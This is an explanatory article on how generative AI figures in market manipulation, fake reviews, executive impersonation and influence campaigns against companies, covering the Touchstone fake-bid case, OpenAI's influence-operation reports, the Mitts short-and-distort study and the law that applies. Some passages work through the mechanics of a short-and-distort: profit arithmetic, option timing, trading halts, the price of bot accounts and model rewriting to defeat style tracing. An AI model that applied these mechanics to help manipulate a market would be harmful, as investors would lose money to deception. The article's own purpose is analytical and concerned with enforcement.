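# Generative AI in coordinated campaigns against companies and markets

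## What counts as a coordinated campaign against a company, and what does generative AI change?

A coordinated campaign against a company is an organised effort to make people act on a false story about the company, a false account of who is telling it, or both. The organisers gain from the actions of these people, who may be investors, shoppers, employees or the general public. Such campaigns are much older than generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from an instruction or a sample. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Documented cases of generative AI use include a forged takeover bid for an oil company and posts by invented Americans. There have also been hoaxes such as a supposed whistleblower's story about food-delivery apps, which DoorDash and Uber both denied.

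### Four schemes, and who pays for each

Market manipulators profit from changes in a share price. In its *Updated Investor Alert* on social media, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns of false rumours that push prices up or down. In a pump-and-dump, the organisers buy shares, spread false good news and sell as the price rises. In a short-and-distort, they sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and then spread false claims to push the price down. Selling borrowed shares in this way, known as short selling, is legal in itself. In both schemes, those who took a position beforehand gain at the expense of investors who traded on the story. In one case, which involved no AI, the SEC accused a man of tweeting, from accounts that imitated well-known research firms, that federal agents were investigating a technology company and that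 a drug company's trial results were tainted. Investors allegedly lost more than $1.5 million.

A fake review is one that does not reflect a real customer's experience, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A seller may buy positive reviews of its own goods or negative reviews of a competitor's. The seller gains customers and the supplier of the reviews earns a fee, while shoppers make worse choices and honest competitors lose sales.

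In executive impersonation, a criminal poses as a company's chief executive or finance director and tells an employee to send money. An email can be enough, but voice cloning, which produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person, lets the criminal try it by telephone as well. A cloned voice is a kind of deepfake, which is synthetic audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Security experts told CBS News that deepfakes have become very easy to make (*AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*). The company loses the money it sends unless a bank or an insurer reimburses it.

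The last scheme, the narrative attack, is an organised effort to spread a damaging story about a company while hiding who is behind it. It usually relies on inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts, automated or run by hand, that misrepresent who runs them. The attack harms the company, but it is harder to tell who gains, because the gain need not be money. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network that in 2022 used inauthentic accounts to denigrate Lynas Rare Earths, a mining company, over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, both judged that the aim was to hurt competitors to China's dominance in rare earths.

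These schemes overlap. A narrative attack by someone who has sold the company's shares short is a short-and-distort, and an impersonator may be trying to move the share price rather than obtain a payment.

### Five steps

The law-firm blog Securities Lawyer 101 divides a short-and-distort campaign into five steps: taking a short position, publishing, amplifying, buying the shares back and disappearing. If the steps are defined slightly more broadly, they fit all four schemes.

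| Step | Market manipulation | Fake reviews | Executive impersonation | Narrative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | A share that a rumour can move | A business that lives by its rating | A firm whose staff can make large payments | A company people already argue about |
| Make the content | False news, a "research" report, forged papers | Reviews in many different voices | A cloned voice, an invented deal | Posts, images, invented people |
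| Distribute it | Social media, message boards, the press | The review site | A call or a message | Inauthentic accounts |
| Get someone to act | Investors buy or sell | Shoppers choose | One employee pays | Customers or officials turn on the company |
| Collect the gain | Close the trade | Take the extra sales | Move the money on | A weaker rival, a changed policy |

The fourth step varies most between schemes. An impersonator has to convince one employee once. A manipulator has to convince enough investors to move a price, often within days, and a narrative attack has to reach a public that can scroll past it.

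### The steps that AI makes cheaper

Nearly all the savings come from the second step. Christopher Woolcott, a British shareholder in the oil and gas company Touchstone Exploration, invented a £154 million takeover bid for it. According to *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*, from Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), he used several false identities and forged documents, and stood to profit if news of the bid raised the share price. *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) reported that ChatGPT produced the bid documents. Woolcott still had to meet the chief executive himself, and put on an American accent to do so. In November 2026 he received a two-year suspended sentence (FCA, *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026).

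Generative AI also saves work on translation and personas, and the best record of this is the OpenAI report that recalls the Lynas affair. The report describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose accounts OpenAI closed. One group wrote requests in Chinese and received short English comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, that blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills. It also requested comic strips and had text added to stock pictures. The other group asked for comments in bulk, in a colloquial tone, and wanted some material in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. Without the software, a team would have had to hire writers in each language and an illustrator. The first group also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, so the software saves some work in the third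 step too.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages.

### The steps that stay expensive

Distribution also looks cheap, and it was cheap before generative AI. Most platforms require a code sent to a working phone number to open an account, and these codes are sold openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) put the average price of a code over a year at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. An earlier study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is about five euro cents a comment, including the account and the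 posting, so generating the text for free can save at most that much per comment. The saving is larger when each text must be long, specific and different from the others, as with reviews or forged contracts.

Producing text cheaply does not give it an audience. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the two groups drew little or no visible engagement, and a set of connected accounts had few or no followers. By contrast, in January 2024 conspirators took over the SEC's own account on X and falsely announced that the regulator had approved exchange-traded funds holding Bitcoin. The price of a bitcoin immediately rose by more than $1,000 and then fell back, according to 1819 News' *Huntsville man sentenced to 14 months in prison*. The announcement had this effect because it came from the SEC's account. One of the conspirators was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's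 *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that AI had yet given these operators an audience, but this may change. A model can keep an invented person chatting plausibly for months, and one of the groups OpenAI caught had planned durable accounts with believable daily lives. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says bots that adapt their messages are becoming more persuasive and harder to spot. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it caught, and the ones it missed may have done better.

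A manipulator also needs money to trade, because a false story earns them nothing without a position in the shares. Options, which are contracts whose value swings sharply with a share price, reduce the amount needed. In June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted the short seller Andrew Left of securities fraud. He had used inexpensive options that expired within five days of his public commentary, according to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. But trades leave records with brokers, and the SEC analyses trading data alongside social media posts, according to Securities Lawyer 101.

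The difficulty for an impersonator is collecting the company's payment. Banks check who their customers are, so the thief needs accounts in other people's names, which text and voice models don't supply. The thief also has to empty those accounts before the company notices the fraud and asks for its money back.

Using AI can even make it harder for a campaign's operators to stay unidentified. The Chinese operators uploaded their own work reports, including their objectives and methods, to ChatGPT for editing, and OpenAI read the reports and published a summary. An open-weight model doesn't carry this risk, because anyone can download it and run it where its maker can't monitor its use. OpenAI was puzzled that the two groups had used American software, since it had earlier found Chinese operations running open-weight models on their own machines.

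Before ChatGPT existed, people could already produce hostile stories about companies in quantity, so the supply of text did little to hold manipulators back. Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School studied 1,720 attacks that pseudonymous authors made on mid-sized and large listed companies between 2010 and 2017. *Petition for Rulemaking on Short and Distort* (Mitts, Coffee and colleagues, 2020) reports that prices fell and then sharply recovered, with more than $20.1 billion of mispricing in all. That figure does not measure fraud, because prices can also recover when a company answers an honest doubt well. Mitts has also served as an expert in manipulation cases.

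### False, coordinated, AI-made

Companies under attack tend to conflate three accusations that can each be true without the others: that the story is false, that someone has organised it, and that AI wrote it.

Hostile criticism is lawful, and a short seller's report is the hardest case because its author profits if readers believe it. Even Mitts and Coffee, who were asking the SEC for tighter rules, accept that short selling helps markets find the right price and that "strongly stated opinions are not fraudulent on their own". Companies have an interest in blurring the distinction between criticism and fraud. Allied Capital lobbied the SEC to investigate the fund manager David Einhorn after he explained publicly why he had bet against it. The SEC closed that investigation and then found that Allied's accounts had failed to reflect its valuations accurately (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate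 Governance, *DOJ & SEC Bring Enforcement Actions Against Short Sellers*, 2024).

A critic can also be wrong without committing fraud. Manipulation, unlike a mistake, requires intent to deceive. In August 2019 Harry Markopolos, who had exposed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, accused General Electric of a $38 billion accounting fraud. GE's shares fell 21% that month but had recovered most of the loss by November. By then, most analysts thought the report was unfounded. Markopolos had disclosed that he would receive a share of another party's trading profits.

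The Left case blurs the line, because deception can concern the speaker's own trading plans. The Justice Department described Left's statements about companies as false and misleading. The law firm Fenwick, in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, instead describes the verdict as the first criminal conviction of an activist short seller based on his trading rather than on false research. Left's disclaimer stated that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he would and should have told his readers so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks the judge's instruction to the jury on this point was mistaken, and Left has said he will appeal. For now, a careful short seller in the United States has to be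 honest about both the company and when he plans to close his position.

In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that punish customers for truthful reviews, and in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a peaceful political boycott of local merchants. Boycotts are organised, so coordination cannot be the test of wrongdoing, and research on social media supports this. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists can be both coordinated and authentic, and that one ill-intentioned person with a fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) treats authenticity and harm as separate dimensions. Crowds also act together without a plan, which *Patterns, Models,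 and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) distinguishes from astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. A company that sees a thousand angry posts in an hour knows it has a problem but not much about who is behind it. Software detects coordination fairly well but has had only limited success in telling real crowds from fake ones.

The speakers in the data-centre posts were invented, but many Americans did worry about electricity prices, and the accounts linked to genuine news stories. The posts deceived readers by hiding who was speaking. OpenAI is not a neutral source on these campaigns, since it depends on data centres and the other Chinese campaign seems to have targeted it directly. X accounts that OpenAI linked to the group ordering comments in bulk falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

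Those last posts were false and apparently coordinated, yet OpenAI found no sign that its models had written them. An AI-written review, meaning a review whose text a model produced, can also be genuine, as when a customer asks a chatbot to turn an honest complaint into good English. A single operation can use both AI-generated and human-written material. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used the chatbot to forge leaked documents. Much of what the centre published, though, was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI could tell the difference because it had access to the operators' accounts, while anyone who has only the finished text usually has to guess.

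## How does a false story about a company move its share price?

A false story moves a share price when enough people sell before anyone can show that the story is false. To profit, the manipulator must then buy the shares back while the price is still down.

### The arithmetic of a short-and-distort

Suppose a short seller borrows 100,000 shares in a company and sells them at $20 each, for $2 million. The seller publishes a false report, shareholders panic and the price drops to $18. The seller buys 100,000 shares for $1.8 million, returns them to the lender and keeps the difference:

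100,000 × ($20 − $18) = $200,000

Borrowing fees and trading costs come out of that. If the lender charges 10% a year, two days' borrowing costs about $1,100. If the seller loses two cents a share to the gap between buying and selling prices on each of the two trades, that costs another $4,000. The trade therefore breaks even if the share price falls by only about five cents.

Getting out is harder, because someone has to sell the manipulator 100,000 shares at the low price, and trading may stop before that happens. US exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is generally 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for the rest. A sudden fall from $20 to $18 is just enough to trigger the pause in a smaller company, but the same fall spread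 over an hour may never trigger it, because the band moves down with the price. An exchange can also halt trading while a company prepares an announcement.

| What happens after the report | Average buy-back price | Gain before fees |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays at $18 while the seller buys | $18.00 | $200,000 |
| The seller's own buying pushes the price up | $18.60 | $140,000 |
| The seller buys 40,000 shares at $18, then trading halts, the company denies the story and trading resumes at $19.80 | $19.08 | $92,000 |
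| The halt and the denial come before the seller has bought any | $19.80 | $20,000 |
| The denial attracts buyers and trading resumes at $20.50 | $20.50 | −$50,000 |

A trading halt does little harm to the manipulator unless somebody uses it to rebut the story. If the company has not responded after five minutes, trading resumes with the rumour unanswered.

Put options, which give their holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, can return several times the money spent on them if the share price falls. If puts at $20 that expire this week cost 40 cents a share, $40,000 buys the right to sell 100,000 shares. If the share price falls to $18, those puts are worth at least $200,000, a gain of $160,000. If a quick denial keeps the price up, the buyer loses at most the original $40,000. The price has to fall before the options expire, so they suit someone who plans to publish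 the bad news and knows when it will appear.

Andrew Left, the short seller whom a jury convicted in June 2026, traded this way on both rising and falling prices. According to the Justice Department, he entered the orders that would close his positions before he published. *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, gives the clearest example, a bet on a rising price. In November 2018, Left bought options on the chipmaker Nvidia that would gain if the share price rose within three days. He then tweeted that his firm was buying and that the shares, which stood at about $143.64, would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the price at $150 to $151, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the shares fell back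 to $144.

### Who sells first

Computer programs that trade on headlines usually react first, because they trade without assessing whether a story is plausible. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, confirmed with outside parties that articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis, were an important source of news for such programs. Retail investors follow as the post spreads, and many will be reacting to the falling price as much as to the accusation. The fall also triggers stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. These add to the selling even though the people who placed them may not have heard the story.

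Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares, protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. This raises costs for every investor who trades that day, including those who ignored the rumour.

Small, thinly traded shares move most because few buyers are waiting. If the standing offers to buy a share between $20 and $19 add up to 10,000 shares, a few frightened holders selling that many can push the price down to $19 within seconds. The same sale would barely affect the price of a company that trades millions of shares an hour. Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner studied false articles about companies and found that they temporarily affected the share prices of small firms but not those of medium-sized and large ones, according to Mitts. But manipulators have trouble betting against small firms' shares, which are hard to borrow,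 and many of which have no traded options. Buying back 100,000 of them quickly would also drive the price up.

### Two false tweets from 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones fell by roughly 145 points within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House denied the story almost at once, and prices recovered within minutes. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed the hack. The US charges filed in 2016 concerned hacking and a hoax, not trading.

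Like the false Bitcoin announcement on the SEC's account, the tweet moved prices because people trusted its source. A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a much smaller dip in 2023. The tweet's effect was brief because reporters standing outside the White House could quickly disprove it. An accusation of accounting fraud is harder to disprove because outsiders can't inspect a company's books.

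The SEC accused James Craig, a Scottish trader, of imitating research firms on Twitter. In January 2013, from an account that resembled that of Muddy Waters, Carson Block's firm, he tweeted that the authorities were investigating Audience, a maker of audio chips. The shares fell 28% before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The next day he imitated Left's Citron Research to attack the drug company Sarepta Therapeutics, whose shares fell 16%. At the scale of the worked example, a 28% fall would have been worth $560,000. Craig made very little, because he traded in small amounts and, by the SEC's account, largely failed to profit from the swings. To make more, he needed a large position before the tweet and a way to close it before the halt. Better text would not have helped him, because neither tweet required any skill in writing.

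### What 1,720 attacks show

Mitts's study of pseudonymous attacks is the largest and most disputed body of evidence on the subject from before generative AI. He collected 14,730 Seeking Alpha articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended betting against a company. Three hired workers checked whether each author's profile identified a real person, and he counted an author as pseudonymous only if all three agreed that it did not. He excluded companies worth less than $2 billion and articles that appeared within a week of another on the same company. He then matched attacks under pen names with attacks under real names on similar companies, using factors including size, profits, industry, volatility and hour of publication.

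Shares fell by about 1% on average after both kinds of attack. After the pseudonymous attacks, they recovered about a third of the loss, which shrank from 1.06% on the second day to 0.73% on the fifth. A $20 share would fall by 21 cents and then regain seven. The short seller in the worked example would have made about $21,000 on an average attack, rather than $200,000. Large gains must come from exceptional cases, such as the 182 articles by first-time authors that preceded or accompanied falls of more than 3%.

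Mitts found his evidence of intent in the options market. On the day of a pseudonymous attack, holdings of puts, which gain when a price falls, rose relative to holdings of calls, which gain when it rises. Exchanges report these holdings a day late, so he concluded that somebody had bought the puts the day before publication. From the second to the fifth day, holdings of calls rose relative to puts, as they would if traders expected the price to recover. Only the author, anyone the author had tipped off and perhaps Seeking Alpha's staff could have known that an article was coming. Mitts could not see who made the trades, and he acknowledges he cannot prove that the authors made them.

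Why would investors keep believing strangers? Mitts answers with a model that Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque published in 1992. Investors start with some probability, ρ, that a writer is honest, and an honest writer's posts prove right with probability p. If a dishonest writer's posts are right half the time, like a coin toss, the chance that the next post is right is

π = ρp + (1 − ρ)/2

and after a post that proves wrong, investors cut their trust to

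(1 − p)ρ / (1 − π)

Suppose p = 0.9, trust in the writer starts at ρ = 0.5, and an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. Bad news from this writer cuts the asset's price from 50 cents to 30. If the news proves wrong, trust drops from 50% to 17%, and the writer's next piece of bad news cuts the price of a similar asset from 50 cents to only 43. After a second mistake, trust falls to 4%, and the writer's news barely moves the price. A writer who adopts a new pen name starts again at 50% trust.

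The data partly fit this. Price recoveries mostly followed articles by authors with no history or no bad record, and pseudonymous authors were more likely to disappear once the market stopped responding to them. But authors writing under their own names also stopped publishing after losing credibility. Mitts found traces of the same writing style under different pen names, but a manipulator could now remove this clue by having a model rewrite each article.

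For each attack, Mitts took the shares traded on the day of publication and the next four trading days, and calculated how much more the sellers would have received at the fifth day's price. The $20.1 billion figure is the sum of these amounts, so it measures money that passed from sellers to buyers. It counts every price change over those days as mispricing, whatever caused it.

Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, disputed almost every part of this. Using Mitts's own data, he found that only 359 of the 1,720 articles, about 21%, disclosed that the author was short, and the shares in those cases did not show the fall and rebound. Mitts replied that some authors might be lying about their positions. Block also found that the rebound came largely from articles within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are volatile anyway, and that it disappeared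 when he lowered the minimum company size from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. He calculated that the $20.1 billion was 0.02% of the companies' combined market value.

The last point is weak because Block's total counts a company's whole value again for every article about it, 35 times for Apple, although most of those shares never changed hands. The earnings objection is much stronger, since Mitts did not match his articles on closeness to an earnings date. He also left out smaller companies because their prices adjust slowly and erratically. That is reasonable, but a result that appears only above a particular company size is fragile. The result also fits poorly with Kogan and colleagues' finding that only small firms' prices bounced back after false articles, though Mitts points out that he studied critical analysis, not invented news.

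The two men also disagree about Mitts's main example. In November 2016 an author called SkyTides accused Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, of covering up misconduct. The shares fell from $35.21 to $32.77 in three days and were back at about $35 two trading days later. Somebody had bought a large number of puts the day before the article. Block replied that SkyTides had attacked the company two weeks earlier, and that similar companies' shares fell and partly recovered over the same days. SkyTides gave him a tax form showing trades in just 14 Insulet put contracts, for a profit of $1,369.91. If the form is complete, someone else bought the puts, and nobody has established why.

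Both men have an interest in the matter, since Block sells short for a living and Mitts consults for companies that short sellers have attacked. In 2020 an English judge rejected as "fundamentally flawed" Mitts's analysis of trading in Burford Capital, a litigation funder that Block's firm had targeted. Left called the study "sloppy" because it did not consider every innocent reason for the trading patterns, according to The Japan Times (2022). The study supports the modest conclusion that some people trade ahead of critical articles and that prices sometimes overshoot, but it does not establish how many of the articles were false.

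### What a prosecutor has to prove

In the United States, the main laws used against false stories are section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They prohibit deception in connection with buying or selling securities, including false statements of fact and half-truths. The SEC has to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material (important to a reasonable investor), that the speaker knew it was false or misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that it was connected to trading. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss. Criminal prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

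Section 9(a)(2) of the same Act prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or moves its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Someone who posts one lie and makes one trade may therefore fall outside it while still breaching Rule 10b-5. Mitts notes that courts have required "something more to create a false impression" of what the market thinks a share is worth before they treat short selling as manipulation.

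True criticism is not a false statement, even if the critic profits from it. Opinion has more protection than a statement of fact because investors need to hear disagreement about what a company is worth, and the US Constitution protects most speech of this kind. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, though, an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that a listener would need. The SkyTides article reads as if it was drafted with these distinctions in mind. It referred to "allegations" of bribery, which could be literally true if someone had alleged bribery, even if none had taken place. Mitts saw no immediate sign of a false statement of fact in the article.

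Cases against short sellers were rare when Reuters' *Short & distort* examined them in 2019, partly because falsehood is hard to prove and partly because companies were reluctant to invite regulators in. Left's prosecutors avoided having to prove falsehood by concentrating on his trading plans. Fenwick notes that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud. The jury acquitted him on four of the counts that concerned individual companies. According to Institutional Investor, Block objects to the jury instruction because *Omnicare* concerned a company's own registration statement, and a commentator on social media owes investors no such duty.

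European law reaches this conduct more directly. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, defines manipulation to include spreading information, including rumours, that gives or is likely to give false signals about a share, if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false. This lets regulators act against carelessness as well as lying. The regulation also covers people who take a position in a share, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect without properly disclosing their interest. It makes separate allowance for journalists, which they lose if they profit from the story or intend to mislead. Britain also has criminal offences of making misleading statements and creating misleading impressions, although Christopher Woolcott, who invented the Touchstone bid, pleaded guilty to fraud and forgery.

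### Following the trades

Because the profit from a false story has to reach someone's account, investigators can look for accounts that took a position shortly before the story appeared and closed it shortly after. In the United States they use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across the country's markets. Outten & Golden's *The SEC's Enforcement Agenda Defined* (2026) explains that the database gives each account holder a unique identifier, so investigators can see when one person has spread a trade over several accounts. They can then ask the broker who the customer is, and ask the social media company for the login records of the account that posted the story. The SEC charged Craig in 2015, after he had tweeted under an alias that it would struggle to identify whoever sent the false messages because they hadn't used real names.

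A regulator could use records of this kind to find out who bought the Insulet puts, which Mitts could not do. Timing alone doesn't prove guilt, since a long-term shareholder may buy puts before an earnings announcement as insurance. Left's trades were persuasive evidence because prosecutors could compare them with his public statements and private messages. In one message about Nvidia, he asked a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money".

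In the EU and Britain, brokers and trading venues must report suspicious orders and trades to the regulator, and investment firms report their transactions with details that identify the client. Manipulators can make themselves harder to trace by trading through accounts abroad or by using swaps, which are private contracts with a bank that pay out based on changes in a share price.

Tracing a trade also takes staff. The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2025 financial year, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years, and closed 1,095 matters without action, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It can act faster by suspending trading in a stock. Between January and early August 2026 it did this to three US-listed companies based in Hong Kong and Singapore because it suspected that manipulators had used social media to drive up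 the prices. A suspension traps the money of everyone who believed the manipulators, as well as the manipulators' own money if they have not yet sold.

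## Has generative AI been used to manipulate markets?

People have tried, but few cases are on the public record, and none has a proven large profit. In the best documented case, Christopher Woolcott invented a bid for Touchstone Exploration and admitted using ChatGPT in the forgery, but the false news never reached the market.

### The Touchstone bid

Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares between May and November 2024, in his own name and those of his wife and son. He was in debt and had trouble with the tax authority, and his barrister said he was trying to win back money he had already lost on Touchstone. He stood to gain about £70,000 if a takeover bid doubled the share price. Because he wanted the price to rise, this was an attempted pump-and-dump rather than a short-and-distort.

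Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) gives the fullest account of his method. He first wrote to Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm he had made up. He used an AOL email address, claiming that malware had knocked out his work account. The offer was £154 million in cash, about twice Touchstone's market value. To show that the buyer could pay, he forged a letter from HSBC confirming £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility. He forged a second letter from a fictitious solicitor at a real law firm. He posted the papers from a stationer's shop in Blackheath.

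Woolcott could gain from this only if other investors heard about it. He joined a Touchstone investors' group on the chat platform Discord, where he planned to leak the news. A leak could have put pressure on the company to make an announcement, because British rules let a listed company delay announcing price-sensitive news only while it stays confidential. He also met Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, at the May Fair Hotel in London, posing as "Greg Thomas", the buyer's representative. He said his client was skiing in Switzerland and pressed for the board to make the bid public.

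Baay thought the offer was too good to be true, since few buyers open with a cash offer at nearly double the share price. Colliander said the company had noticed several warning signs before Baay agreed to the meeting. Woolcott's plan depended on persuading the people best placed to check his story, who could call the bank and the law firm named on the letters.

Other forgers have avoided that obstacle. In 2015 somebody filed a bogus offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. The filing contained spelling mistakes, but Avon's shares still rose by as much as 20%. In November 2023 the property investor Jonathan Larmore issued a press release offering many times the market price for shares in the office company WeWork, and the shares more than doubled in after-hours trading. The release came out too late for Larmore to profit from the options he had bought,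 but he still received a five-year prison sentence, which Colliander compares with Woolcott's suspended one.

The FCA opened its criminal investigation in March 2025. Investigators used transaction reports, phone records, receipts, CCTV footage and material they seized in searches. They found that three phone numbers, supposedly belonging to different people, had all been used in the same handset. A parking payment showed that Woolcott's car had been near the shop where he posted the documents, and Baay picked him out at an identity parade.

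Woolcott pleaded guilty in September 2026 to one count of fraud by false representation and three of making a false instrument (a forged document). The fraud charge suited the facts because it requires only a dishonest statement made with intent to gain, whether or not it succeeds. British market abuse law also prohibits attempts, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes those provisions as directly relevant to fake takeover approaches. The sentence, which the FCA announced on 10 November 2026, came with 200 hours of unpaid work and just over £4,600 in costs.

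### What ChatGPT did for him

The prosecutor described a smaller role for ChatGPT than Colliander had, telling the court that Woolcott had admitted to "using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance", downloading the logos from Google and improvising the signatures. So ChatGPT probably supplied the format and wording of a letter from a bank or solicitor, which Woolcott had no professional reason to know. He could have copied both from examples online, though more slowly and perhaps less convincingly.

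The false names, the phone, the Discord account, the share purchases and the Boston accent were his own work. The letters could not make the price plausible, and a call to HSBC would have exposed even a better-written one. The FCA did not need to know who had drafted them, because the evidence that identified him came from trades, phones and a car park.

Woolcott's use of ChatGPT is public because he told investigators about it. The FCA's notice of his guilty plea mentions forged documents and false identities but not the software, a reasonable omission because forgery is the same offence whatever tool the forger uses. Other cases may have involved AI without anyone recording it.

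### The Pentagon image

A false image moved prices slightly on 22 May 2023. Shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, Twitter accounts began sharing a picture of black smoke beside a large building and claiming there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. One account had a paid verification badge and posed as a news feed from the financial news agency Bloomberg. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the story.

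The Dow Jones fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13, according to CNN. The S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% to a loss of 0.15%. Bloomberg put the fall at about 0.3%. The Dow's drop was roughly 0.25%, compared with about 1% after the Associated Press tweet of 2013. Prices had recovered before the local fire department denied the story at 10:27, presumably because traders noticed that no news agency was confirming it and no other pictures had appeared.

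The dip was tiny in percentage terms. In the earlier worked example of 100,000 shares at $20, a 0.17% fall would bring in $3,400, less than the $4,000 cost of the trades. Futures on the whole index are much cheaper to trade, so someone who had bet on a fall in advance could have made money in those four minutes. No regulator has publicly identified such a person or the maker of the image.

Experts judged that AI made the picture, but this has not been established. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed to visual flaws, such as a fence that blends into the crowd barriers. How the image was made may have mattered less than the account's badge and its use of Bloomberg's name. On 7 April 2025, a false headline that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs took the S&P 500 from a steep loss to a gain of more than 3% before officials denied it. It did this without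 an image or AI, and investors badly wanted it to be true.

### Deepfakes that sell investments

Regulators have much more evidence of deepfakes in ordinary investment fraud. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), filed in federal court in Colorado that December, accuses four "investment clubs" and three supposed cryptocurrency platforms of taking at least $14 million from American retail investors between January 2024 and January 2025.

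The clubs recruited members through social media advertisements, some of which featured deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" commented on the economy and an "assistant" dealt with them day to day. Participants in the scheme apparently posted screenshots of winning trades. The professor later directed members to a trading platform called Morocoin, Berge or Cirkor, which displayed real cryptocurrency prices next to the customer's balance. The platforms claimed to hold government licences, but the SEC alleges that no trading took place on any of the platforms.

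Most of the losses came next, when the organisers offered new tokens that they likened to shares in an initial public offering. One was NNET, supposedly issued by a brain-implant company called NeuralNet, which did not exist. One investor bought at $2, saw the price in his account rise above $16 and believed he had made about $133,300. Investors who tried to withdraw had to pay fees first. One Morocoin customer sent more than $1 million in seven wires to accounts in China and Hong Kong, according to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*.

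These are allegations, and AI plays a smaller role in them than press coverage suggested. The Record reported that "many" of the advertisements used deepfakes and that the clubs sent AI-generated tips, but the SEC alleges that only "some" used deepfakes and that the claim of AI-generated trading signals was false. The deepfakes brought in customers, and after that "AI" was mainly a sales pitch. AI was also mainly a sales pitch in two schemes the SEC described in October 2026, which promoted supposed AI trading bots with fake regulatory documents and took at least $15.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026).

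The clubs deceived people but did not manipulate a market, because NNET had no market and the organisers entered its price themselves. The SEC (2025) therefore charged the defendants under the general antifraud provisions, including Rule 10b-5, and not under the ban on manipulative trading in section 9(a)(2). The clubs did not target a real company either, although the advertisements misused the faces of professionals.

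In April 2024 the National Stock Exchange of India warned investors about deepfake videos of its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, recommending shares. The exchange did not say who was behind the videos or whether anyone had traded on them. Using such a video to promote a thinly traded share that the forger already owned would be a pump-and-dump. The direct victims of that scheme are the people who buy at the inflated price, but an honest company can also suffer when its shares soar and collapse.

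### No known short-and-distort

As of early December 2026, no regulator or prosecutor appears to have brought a case over a short-and-distort scheme that used generative AI. The hoax about food-delivery apps used AI-made material against listed companies, but nobody has publicly tied it to a trade.

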